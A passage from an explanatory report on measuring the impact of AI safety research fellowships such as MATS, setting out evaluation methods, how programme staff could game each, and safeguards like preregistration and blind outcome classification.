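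Such a task would measure research skill more directly than a job title does. Evaluators would still have to judge which topics matter, and those judgements caused most of the uncertainty in the Center for AI Safety's estimates of quality-adjusted research years.

### How could programmes game these methods?

Every method gives the people who run it some room to improve the result.

| Method | Bias it removes | How a programme could game it |
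|---|---|---|
| Near-miss comparison | Most of the selection effect near the threshold | Change scores after deciding whom to admit |
| Lottery | The selection effect among people in the draw | Give the winners more help than fellows normally receive |
| Difference in differences | Fixed differences between the groups, and trends they share | Choose a comparison group that is likely to fall behind |
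| Question to employers | The assumption that nobody else could have done the job | Ask only about posts that were hard to fill |
| Blind review | Reviewers' respect for a programme's name | Train fellows for the test task |

Researchers can partly check whether staff moved favoured applicants above the threshold by comparing applicants' records from before they applied. If staff had done this, those just above the threshold would probably have better records than those just below. Bol and colleagues compared publications and citations this way and found no jump at the threshold before the grants.

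A study that a programme never publishes is harder to detect. The same reader from global health pointed out that MATS could analyse its old data privately and share them only if the answer was flattering. It could also try several definitions of success. If a programme had no effect and its staff tried 15 independent definitions, they would have a more than 50% chance of finding at least one result that was statistically significant at the 5% level. Real definitions overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

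The evaluator recommends publishing the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data, then having someone classify the outcomes without knowing who took part. Since many alumni list their fellowship on LinkedIn, someone else would first have to remove it from the profiles the classifier reads. Funders could make the study harder to suppress by asking several programmes to agree, before anyone looks up any applicants, that the results will be published whatever they are.
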